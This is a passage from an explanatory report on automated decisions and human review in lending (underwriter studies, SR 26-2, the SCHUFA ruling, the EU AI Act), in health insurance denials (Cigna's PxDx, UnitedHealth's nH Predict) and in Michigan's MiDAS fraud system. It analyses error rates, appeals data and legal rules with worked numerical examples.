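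According to the later journal version of *Rise of the Machines*, underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results got much worse while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady. The gap was also wider where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's, for example if an underwriter wanted to please a dealer. These findings weaken the case for the usual plan of automating easy cases and giving hard ones to people. An application near the cut-off is worth an underwriter's time only if the underwriter can find out something the algorithm doesn't know.

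That experiment took place in stable economic conditions. Khoei studied how automated lending performed when COVID-19 arrived. Lenders in her data automated more decisions above certain FICO scores, so she compared defaults on loans just above and just below those scores. She found no significant difference before the pandemic, but after it began, defaults rose on automated loans relative to those that people had underwritten.

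The underwriters had responded to the crisis by making smaller and shorter loans. Khoei thinks they also anticipated layoffs in the worst-hit industries and gave less weight to credit scores that looked too good because lenders had let borrowers postpone payments. In a separate comparison, lenders that had automated everything did worse than those that used both automated and human underwriting. The extra defaults were concentrated among borrowers with lower incomes, lower credit scores and larger loans relative to the value of the car.

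Khoei's lenders didn't assign applications at random, so her evidence is weaker than the experiment's, but the two results are compatible. A model trained on past loans predicts well while the future resembles the past. When conditions change, it can misjudge many applicants at once. If the true risk rises to 1.5 times the prediction, applicants with a predicted risk of 5% have a true risk of 7.5%, and the lender loses an average of $80 on each.

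A lender can notice this without having someone read every application. A manager could lower the cut-off on the model's scale from 6.25% to about 4.2% in a day, or stop lending. Khoei reports that some online lenders to small businesses stopped lending in March 2020. But either response also shuts out applicants whose jobs are safe, whom an underwriter might be able to identify. Lenders with underwriters sent them only modestly more applications during the pandemic, because existing staff were already busy and hiring was slow. A lender that intends to rely on underwriters in a crisis has to employ enough of them beforehand.

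### Discrimination by loan officers and by scores

A loan officer may treat an applicant worse because of their race, but software that isn't given the applicant's race can't do this directly. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* summarises a study of US mortgages. In-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. The researchers estimate that discrimination by loan officers kept 0.74 to 1.3 million minority applicants from getting a mortgage from 2009 to 2015. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed these loans, so the researchers argue that refusing them made no commercial sense and must have come from bias. However, algorithmic lenders still charged minority borrowers more.

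Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found a smaller role for bias. They used confidential application data that included the output of race-blind underwriting software. Minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and more debt, and the software was less likely to approve them. These measured risks explained most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals. A gap of one or two percentage points remained, at least partly because of risks the researchers couldn't observe directly. If they are right, replacing loan officers with software would do less for fairness than the earlier study implies, because the software also counts the financial differences that cause most of the gap.

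Scores can also disadvantage a group by being less informative about its members. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the applicants have a 4% risk of default and half have a 12% risk. The first group has long credit records, so the model can distinguish the halves and approves the safer one. The second has short records, so the model assigns everyone the average risk, 8%, and refuses them all. The second group's safe borrowers get no loans, even though the prediction is correct on average and nobody intended to treat the group differently. More data, such as records of rent payments, would help them, and so would a loan officer with time to ask questions. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) points out that landlords, insurers and employers also use credit scores, so the problem extends beyond lending.

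### What US bank regulators expect

For 15 years, the main American guidance on checking such models was SR 11-7, an April 2011 supervisory letter on model risk management. Model risk is the potential for financial harm from a model that is wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026, three federal bank regulators replaced the letter with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, the regulators also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

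The new guidance describes validation, which normally comes before a bank first uses a model. Reviewers examine the model's design, data and assumptions, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get it changed. Unlike a loan officer, who can object to one applicant's score, a validator can have the model withdrawn.

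Back-testing compares a model's predictions with outcomes. Suppose a bank made 2,000 loans to people with a predicted risk of 4.5%. If the prediction is right, the bank should expect about 90 defaults, and the number would usually fall between 72 and 108. If 126 borrowers default, the true risk is probably about 6.3%, just above the cut-off in the earlier example. The bank should then recalibrate the model or stop making these loans. This calculation assumes that borrowers default independently. In a recession they don't, so a bad result may reflect the economy as well as a flaw in the model.

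Because defaults take months or years to appear, a bank also needs to watch for drift in things it can measure immediately. It can compare this month's applicants with the people whose records it used to build the model, and count how many new borrowers miss their first payment. Under the guidance, banks should consider changes in products, customers, data and market conditions. There is no set schedule for these checks, and their frequency depends on the model.

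Scores from outside suppliers are harder to check, since the supplier may keep the code, data and method secret. The guidance still expects the bank to understand how such a product works and to monitor its results. The bank can at least monitor the results, because it knows which of its borrowers defaulted.

#### Limits of the guidance

SR 26-2 is not enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to be relevant mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks can do much less to check and manage models they consider immaterial, and may use a model before validating it if the need is urgent and they limit its use or monitor it more closely.

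The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other machine-learning models, so a statistical model that predicts default is within its scope, while a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements, or an agent that handles the whole application, is not. Banks are supposed to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems under their own governance. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy, reported in July that US bank regulators were planning to request information about both generative AI and AI agents.

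Model risk management also concentrates on the bank's losses, whereas fair-lending tests are meant to protect applicants. A tester checks whether a model uses race, sex or a close proxy, such as a postcode. The tester then compares approval rates and prices between groups, and looks for an alternative model that predicts defaults about as well with a smaller gap. In the example of the two groups with different credit records, the first check would find nothing, but the comparison of approval rates would reveal the problem.

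US law also entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. With a simple points-based score, a lender can find these by checking where the applicant lost the most points. Someone who needs 640 points and has 610 might have lost 45 for a recent missed payment and 30 for high card balances. If the missed payment belongs to another person with the same name, correcting the record would raise the score to 655, enough to qualify. A loan officer might have discovered the mistake by asking about the missed payment. Without the officer, the applicant has to read the notice, recognise the error and get it corrected.

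### Refused applicants leave no outcome

A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so back-testing a credit model covers only approved loans. In the pivotal trial of the autonomous eye test, by contrast, researchers examined patients with negative results as well as positive ones, so they could count false negatives as well as false positives.

This can mislead a lender that is about to remove its loan officers. Suppose officers approved low-scoring applicants only if they saw something reassuring, such as many years in the same job. These borrowers defaulted 5% of the time, although low scorers as a whole would have defaulted 12% of the time. A model trained on past loans will put the risk for low scorers at 5%, and this will look accurate because the records include only the low scorers whom officers approved. Since 5% is below the 6.25% cut-off, the software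 will approve all low scorers, and the lender will lose an average of $368 on each of these loans.

A lender would discover from its losses that a model underestimates risk, but it may never discover that a model overestimates it. If a model estimates the default risk of self-employed applicants at 9% when it is really 4%, and the lender refuses them all, the lender collects no evidence that the model is wrong. Back-testing is therefore much better at finding errors that cost the lender money than errors that deny people credit.

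One remedy is to approve a random sample of applicants who fall below the usual standard. If the lender made 500 such loans to self-employed people and the model was right, about 45 would default and the experiment would cost $88,000. If their true risk was 4%, only about 20 would default, a difference too large to blame on chance. The lender would then know that it had been giving up $144 of expected profit on every such applicant, or $1.44 million a year with 10,000 applicants annually.

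Lenders can check whether applicants they refused repaid loans from other lenders, but this covers only those whom another lender accepted, who were probably safer than the rest. Reject inference, a set of statistical methods for estimating the missing outcomes, depends on assumptions about refused applicants that a lender can't test without lending to some of them.

The same gap affects comparisons between people and software. Either one can reduce defaults by refusing more applicants. The default rates in Jansen and colleagues' experiment come from approved loans, so they don't show how many good borrowers each method turned away.

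### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, so it matters whether a credit score counts as such a decision. These decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

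SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and delete entries she said were wrong. The company told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

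In *OQ v Land Hessen*, the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. It held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score and a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer, continue or end a contract. The Court considered three conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA had produced the score automatically. The score also affected OQ significantly because, as the German court had found, banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

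The Court was also concerned that people would lose protection if only the bank's action counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score, and the bank usually couldn't because it didn't know it. Treating the score as a decision places the duty to explain on the company that has the information. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never invokes it. According to the National Law Review, the case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden to determine whether German law provides a valid exception.

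The judgment doesn't specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, stresses that the outcome depended on the factual finding that a poor score nearly always leads to refusal. A lender that refuses 98% of low-scoring applicants seems to be covered, but one that refuses 60% of them after looking at their income and savings may not be. Having an employee sign each refusal shouldn't make much difference if the employee nearly always follows the score. Brief human sign-off in health insurance raises a similar question.

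A lender could escape the ruling by telling its underwriters to give the score less weight. That might make its decisions worse, since the algorithm outperformed the underwriters in the car-loan experiment. A better option is to keep the automated decision under one of the exceptions and offer a proper review to anyone who asks. Those who ask are likely to include people who know something the score doesn't reflect, such as an error in their record or a new job. This uses underwriters where they can add the most, although it doesn't help applicants who don't know they can ask.

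Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed rewriting it as part of a package to simplify data rules. EDRi, a digital rights group, welcomed an early compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, because it appeared to drop the change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The current wording stays in force unless the Council and the European Parliament agree on a new one.

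### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when its purpose is to detect fraud. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Lenders must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

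Article 14 does not require a person to approve each loan. A lender could comply while its software decides most applications, as long as trained staff supervise it and can intervene. The Act and the GDPR therefore give people different jobs:

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Whoever makes the automated decision, which may be the credit agency | The system's developer and the lender that uses it |
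| What the person does | Reviews an individual decision when the applicant asks | Supervises the system and can override or stop it |
| Applies from | May 2018 | 2 December 2027 |

The AI Act's rules for credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them this year in an amending regulation. One reason was that the technical standards developers need were late, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. Banks welcomed the delay, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026).

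Many existing credit models may stay outside the rules for longer. The Act will cover a private lender's system that was in use before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. This gives lenders a reason to keep an old model, even when drift has made it less accurate and a new one would serve customers better.

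## Health insurance denials: how much review counts as a human decision

Under the EU's SCHUFA ruling, a credit score counts as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily enough. American health insurers face a similar dispute. They say doctors make every decision to refuse payment on medical grounds, while patients suing them say software decides and the doctors merely sign. The two best-known systems are Cigna's PxDx, which checks claims against a list, and UnitedHealth's nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care.

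An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money unless the patient appeals. It therefore has less reason to find out whether its reviewers catch wrongful refusals than a lender has to check its approvals, because a lender loses money when it approves the wrong applicant.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

PxDx is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses it accepts for each. The software compares every claim with the list, and Cigna pays automatically if the codes match. According to former employees, whose accounts are summarised in Consumer Action (2023), the algorithm flags the mismatches and company doctors sign off on the denials in batches. Most items on the list cost a few hundred dollars, and the former employees said Cigna knew that many patients would pay such a bill to avoid the trouble of an appeal.

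According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

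Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. A former official who helped conceive the program said that the team had worried about a "legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers approved the program.

Cigna's explanation may be true, but it covers only the claims that match. A mismatch can mean that the test was unnecessary, a clerk entered the wrong code, or the doctor had a good reason the list doesn't cover. Someone has to open the patient's file to tell which, and the reporters found that Cigna's doctors could deny a claim without opening it.

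Proper review would have been affordable. Spending five minutes on each of 300,000 claims would take 25,000 hours, or about two months' work for 75 full-time doctors. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, each review would cost $12.50. For a $300 test, patients and the insurer together would come out ahead if review corrected more than about one wrongful denial in every 24 claims. But the insurer would pay for both the review and the tests approved as a result.

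Two Cigna members sued in California in 2023, arguing that state rules require a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim, The Hospitalist reported. Cigna was still fighting the case in September 2026 (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*), so no trial has tested the 1.2-second figure, which comes from journalists.

### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

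Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that provides Medicare benefits under contract with the government. When a member leaves hospital for a skilled nursing facility, the plan can stop paying once it judges the member no longer needs that level of care. Potter describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died, and his estate is now the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action.

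UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth makes nH Predict. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) describes how nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of six million patients in a database, then predicts a length of stay and a discharge date. The complaint alleges that these predictions became the decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a very different account.

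| Question | Plaintiffs' allegation | UnitedHealth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is nH Predict for? | Setting the date when payment stops | Helping staff and families plan for discharge |
| Who denies coverage? | The software, in place of doctors | Only physician medical directors, who do not rely on the software |
| Can staff depart from the prediction? | The company disciplines or dismisses those who do | It denies this |
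| Do stays have to match the prediction? | Yes, to within 1% of the projected days | It denies this |

Potter, a long-standing critic of the industry, says that naviHealth's internal documents showed the 1% target for 2023. For one patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to an average across patients, staff would have more freedom over individual stays but little overall. A coordinator with 50 such patients would have ten extra days to divide among them, and a single patient who needed 31 days would exceed that.

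The process UnitedHealth describes has one real safeguard. Care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but can't deny it. If they are unsure whether a stay is still necessary, they refer the case to a medical director, who reviews the patient's clinical information.

However, by the same account, the software has some influence before the doctor sees the case. Coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a stay, although UnitedHealth says that they choose the final dates. Every review is an opportunity to end coverage. If each one carried a 10% chance of denial, a patient with four reviews would have a 34% chance of losing coverage. The tool could therefore affect how many people lose coverage even if no doctor saw its predictions.

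A Senate investigation cited in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding can't show what caused the rise, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures. Some of the additional denials may also have been correct.

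#### Where the case stands

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He let two contract claims continue, which depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Either side could therefore win whether or not the denials were medically correct.

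In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on how it designed nH Predict, what savings it expected, how it evaluated and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, and how its internal AI board oversaw the tool. The company can keep the source code and underlying data private. The court put off deciding the central question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

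*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and schedules the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may have changed, because on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to others (*Minute Entry*, 2026). Three days later, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the main allegations.

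Texas has since opened its own inquiry into UnitedHealth. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials*, reports that the attorney general, Ken Paxton, is looking for evidence that the company broke state consumer law. The inquiry does not itself establish that it did.

### Why successful appeals don't reveal the error rate

The best-known claim about nH Predict is that it has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs base this on their allegation that patients who challenge a denial win more than 90% of the time. They make that allegation "upon information and belief", which means they expect to prove it but don't yet have direct knowledge. They also say only about 0.2% of members appeal.

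Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 20 of them (0.2%), and 18 of the appeals succeed (90%). Nobody has examined the other 9,980. The appeals alone are therefore consistent with anywhere from 18 mistakes (an error rate of 0.18%), if all the unexamined denials were correct, to 9,998 (99.98%), if all of them were wrong.

To narrow the range, we would need to know how much more likely people are to appeal when a denial is wrong. The required ratio for a 90% success rate is:

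| True share of denials that are wrong | How much more likely a wrongly denied patient must be to appeal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81 times |
| 30% | 21 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | Equally likely |

The plaintiffs' figure of 90% is based on the assumption in the last row. Patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the true error rate is probably lower. But for it to be as low as 10%, they would have to appeal wrongful denials far more often than correct ones, and some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal.

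The 0.2% also comes from the wrong market. A footnote in the complaint attributes it to Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves, in 2021. For Medicare Advantage, KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports 4.1 million denials of prior authorisation, which is the insurer's approval of care before the patient receives it. Of these denials, 11.5% were appealed, and 80.7% of the appeals at least partly succeeded, so insurers fully or partly reversed about 380,000 denials.

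These figures are much more informative. They imply that at least 9.3% of all the denials (0.115 × 0.807) would have been overturned if every one had been appealed, although the upper limit is still about 98%. Even the 9.3% weren't necessarily all bad decisions. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the service. In that case the first reviewer might have been right on the evidence available, although a phone call to the doctor could have avoided the denial.

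Success rates also depend on the appeal process. Medicare Advantage plans have to send any denial they uphold to an independent reviewer, which may encourage them to reverse weak denials before that review. Among the largest insurers in 2025, appeals succeeded 67% of the time in Medicare Advantage but 43% in marketplace plans. The rate ranged from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene. Centene may reconsider denials more generously, so we can't conclude from these rates that it makes twice as many mistakes.

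nH Predict's error rate is the share of all its predictions that were wrong, including those for patients whose coverage continued. None of this evidence measures that rate, because appeals test only denials, which are decisions by the organisation as a whole.

Independent clinicians could get a much better estimate of the share of denials that were wrong by reviewing a random sample. With 400 denials, the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points. Insurers can check denials this way because the patient's medical record exists whether or not the insurer pays, whereas a lender never sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

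### What the law asks of the reviewer

Cigna's doctors signed their denials, so a rule that required only a doctor's signature would have changed nothing. Newer rules describe, with varying precision, what the reviewer must do.

| Rule | Main requirement | Could a doctor comply by signing unread batches? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules, from 2024 | The insurer considers the patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes, and a suitable professional reviews each medical denial | No |
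| California's SB 1120, from 2025 | A licensed professional decides, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | No |
| Nebraska's LB 77, from 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a medical denial | Possibly, if the signature counts as another basis |
| Texas's SB 815, from 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse decision "wholly or partly" | Unclear, because the insurer may say that the software only flagged the claim |
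| Arizona's HB 2175, from July 2026 | A medical director reviews each medical denial individually and uses independent judgement | No |

SB 1120 also bars insurers' AI tools from relying solely on data about groups, and lets state regulators inspect the tools. Medicare's 2024 guidance covers a tool very similar to nH Predict. It lets insurers use software to predict a patient's length of stay, but they can't end care based on the prediction alone and must reassess the patient first.

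These rules have gaps. State insurance laws mostly don't bind Medicare Advantage plans, or employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, so SB 1120 wouldn't protect a Californian in Lokken's position. An insurer might also argue that rejecting a mismatched code is an administrative step, outside rules on medical necessity. The larger problem is proving how much review took place, because a doctor who glances at the record and accepts the software's answer may leave the same paperwork as one who thought about it for ten minutes.

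#### Medicare's own pilot

On 1 January 2026 Medicare began testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in its traditional, government-run programme. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers six states and a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some nerve stimulators. Private technology companies screen the requests, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a request fails Medicare's criteria.

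Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for the quality of their work, so they have the same interest in refusals as an insurer. Requiring a clinician helps only if the clinician can disagree without reducing the company's income or harming their own prospects there.

Becker's Payer Issues' *53 million Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests in 2024* suggests using the Medicare Advantage figures as a reference point for the pilot, but comparing denial rates directly would be misleading. Traditional Medicare already denied 22.9% of its few prior authorization requests in 2024, while Medicare Advantage plans denied 7.7% of a far larger and more varied set. A high denial rate in the pilot could mean that Medicare chose the right services to check or that the companies deny too many requests. Reviewing a random sample of denials would help distinguish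 the two.

### How to test whether review is real

Time per case is the easiest test, because software can log it. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But insurers should report the spread of times as well as the average, since a few long reviews can hide thousands of instant ones. Staff numbers alone don't show how long reviews take. UnitedHealth reports about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays and 122 medical directors. A director would have nearly 20 minutes per case if each coordinator referred two cases a day, but four minutes if each referred ten.

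Logs can also show whether the reviewer opened the record and whether the record included the treating doctor's notes. A reviewer who sees only the software's summary can't find facts that the summary omits.

Reviewers' authority to disagree with the software is harder to observe. An outsider would want to know what happened to the reviewers who disagreed most often, and whether pay or targets depended on following the software. The evaluation and discipline records that the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce could help answer this. If staff who often extended stays beyond the prediction had worse evaluations than equally accurate colleagues, the plaintiffs' account would become much more plausible.

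Override rates look like a direct measure but are easy to misread. Suppose that software recommends 10,000 denials at each of three insurers, and doctors at each reverse 500, or 5%:

| Insurer | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones that doctors reverse | Correct ones that doctors reverse | Wrongful denials left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5,000 | 500 | 0 | 4,500 |
| C | 500 | 25 | 475 | 475 |

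Insurer A's reviewers are excellent, B's miss most of the errors, and C's do no better than chance at choosing which denials to reverse. An override rate of zero would be suspicious in a large and varied set of cases, but a rate of 5% doesn't by itself show how good the review is.

A regulator could tell the three apart with planted test cases. It would write realistic files in which the software recommends a denial although the record clearly supports coverage, and mix them into the doctors' ordinary work. Of 100 such files, doctors at A would catch about 100, those at B about ten, and those at C about five. The regulator would also need to include files in which denial is correct, because otherwise a doctor could pass by approving everything. Airports test X-ray screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags.

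The planted files directly measure the catch rate and wrongful override rate, and no patient's coverage depends on them. If doctors catch none of 30 wrong recommendations, their true catch rate is probably below 10%. Doctors may work more carefully if they recognise a test, so the files have to look ordinary and arrive throughout the year. The insurer shouldn't write the files, because it could make the errors easy to spot.

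UnitedHealth could test whether nH Predict influences denials by hiding the tool's predictions from staff for a random half of patients and comparing denial rates between the two groups. Length of stay would be a worse measure, because good discharge planning may also send people home sooner. With about 700 patients in each group, the experiment would probably detect a rise in denials from 10% to 15%. If the rates were the same, UnitedHealth would have good evidence for its claim that the tool only supports planning.

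Current public reporting doesn't show how much human review a denial received. Under a 2024 federal rule, insurers must publish their approval and denial rates, the share of denials overturned on appeal and how long patients wait for an answer. KFF notes that they don't have to publish the number of requests or appeals, or break the results down by service. The median wait for a standard decision in Medicare Advantage is about one day, but that doesn't show how much of the day a doctor spent on the case.

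## Benefit debts and fraud findings: removing caseworkers in Michigan and Australia

Health insurers still had doctors sign their denials, however brief the review. Two public agencies went further and took caseworkers out of decisions they used to make. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse unemployed people of fraud, and between 2015 and 2019, Australia used a scheme known as Robodebt to demand that people repay benefits. Michigan later reversed about 70% of the fraud findings it reviewed, and Australia cancelled every debt that relied on the scheme's main calculation.

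Both systems were mostly rule-based software that applied rules people had written. They are still relevant to AI because the agencies automated accusations against individuals that staff had previously checked, and most of what went wrong didn't depend on how the software worked internally.

### How MiDAS turned a discrepancy into fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013 to replace a 30-year-old mainframe. The system's goals included better customer service, more accurate data and lower operating costs, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says the state also wanted to reduce fraud and raise revenue.

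Court records describe how the system handled a suspicious case:

1. The software compared the claimant's application with the employer's records and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and asked for a reply within ten days, according to a court opinion published by vLex.
3. If the claimant didn't reply, or chose certain answers, the software recorded a finding of fraud. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) calls the rules behind this step "logic trees".
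4. The agency demanded the benefits back with penalties and interest. The system mailed monthly notices and started the process of seizing tax refunds.

Some discrepancies came from the agency's own arithmetic. Benefits depend on weekly earnings, but the agency often had an employer's wage figure for a whole quarter, so it spread the wages evenly across the weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in the first seven weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six, the agency's method would show earnings of $500 in every week, including the six in which the claimant had truthfully reported none.

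Claimants could also fail to reply for innocent reasons. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), Teddy Broe said he missed the agency's messages because it had sent them to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. The agency demanded more than $8,000 and took his tax refunds, but decided in his favour six months later. Grant Bauserman protested on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency seized his tax refund before it concluded that he had been eligible all along.

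Silence is good evidence of guilt only if guilty people are much more likely than innocent people to stay silent. Suppose half of the people who receive a questionnaire have committed fraud, and that 60% of the guilty and 50% of the innocent ignore it. Then about 55% of those who stay silent are guilty, hardly more than the 50% among everyone who received the questionnaire. An agency that treats silence as proof would wrongly accuse about 45 of every 100 people who don't reply.

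The questionnaires were also hard to answer well. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the agency's forms didn't adequately tell claimants that it suspected them of fraud. By contrast, refused loan applicants in the United States are entitled to specific reasons for the refusal.

### What the 93% and 44% figures measure

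News reports often say that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time. That figure comes from a partial review, requested by Congressman Sander Levin, of findings the software had made alone. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported on the review that December, and Michigan Building Trades (2017) gives the underlying numbers as 20,965 of 22,427 cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed the rest. It published interim results for cases with some staff involvement in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

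| Review | Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial, 2016 | Software alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Interim, May 2017 | Software, then staff | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final, August 2017 | Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final, August 2017 | Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 44% should therefore be compared with 85%, not 93%. If the final total includes all the cases in the partial review, the agency reversed about 74% of the other automated findings, a smaller share than in that first batch.

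The gap between 85% and 44% is still large, but the investigators may not account for all of it, because the agency didn't assign cases to them at random. The software flagged every case first, and the ones the agency then referred to investigators may have been stronger or weaker than average. The review also covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so it didn't count the flags that investigators had dismissed.

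These gaps in the data allow very different conclusions. Suppose that 850 of every 1,000 flags were wrong in both groups. For 44% of the investigators' findings to be wrong, they must have dismissed about 732 of the 850 wrong flags, or 86%, and upheld the other 118 along with the 150 correct ones. But if only 44% of the flags they received were wrong, investigators could have approved every flag and produced the same error rate.

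A reversal also didn't always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. In these cases the software had found a real overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud. The final review left out 4,955 cases that claimants had already taken through the appeals process.

The interim review contains the best evidence on what the staff contributed. Of the fraud findings reversed in these staff-assisted cases, 72% had relied on averaging wages over a quarter. The employees had either applied the same bad method as the software or accepted its result. Caseworkers can correct a faulty rule only if the agency lets them depart from it.

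### Why Michigan's warnings took so long to work

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against using the decision trees to find fraud, and that his advice "went unheeded". The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan couldn't establish which director had received it.

Appeals were another warning. FOX 17 (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that claimants appealed. As with insurance denials, people who appeal aren't a random sample, so the true error rate could have been much lower than 92%. But the agency should still have checked a random sample of its findings at once. The state auditor also found that the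 agency hadn't properly notified people it accused in 2014, so some missed the deadline to appeal and aren't counted in the appeal results.

In August 2015 Michigan Public (2015) reported that two professors had written to the US Department of Labor. One of them, Gray, said the system might send a claimant five or six notices of ineligibility where staff would have sent one, and then accuse the claimant of fraud for each. That month the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, had the automatic fraud findings switched off after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. The system had been running for 22 months.

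The agency switched off the feature without accepting the criticism. In September the Department of Labor wrote that fraud findings require a complete investigation and that an automated system may not make them. Moffet-Massey replied that her staff had searched the rules and found no such limit. The department formally found a violation in November.

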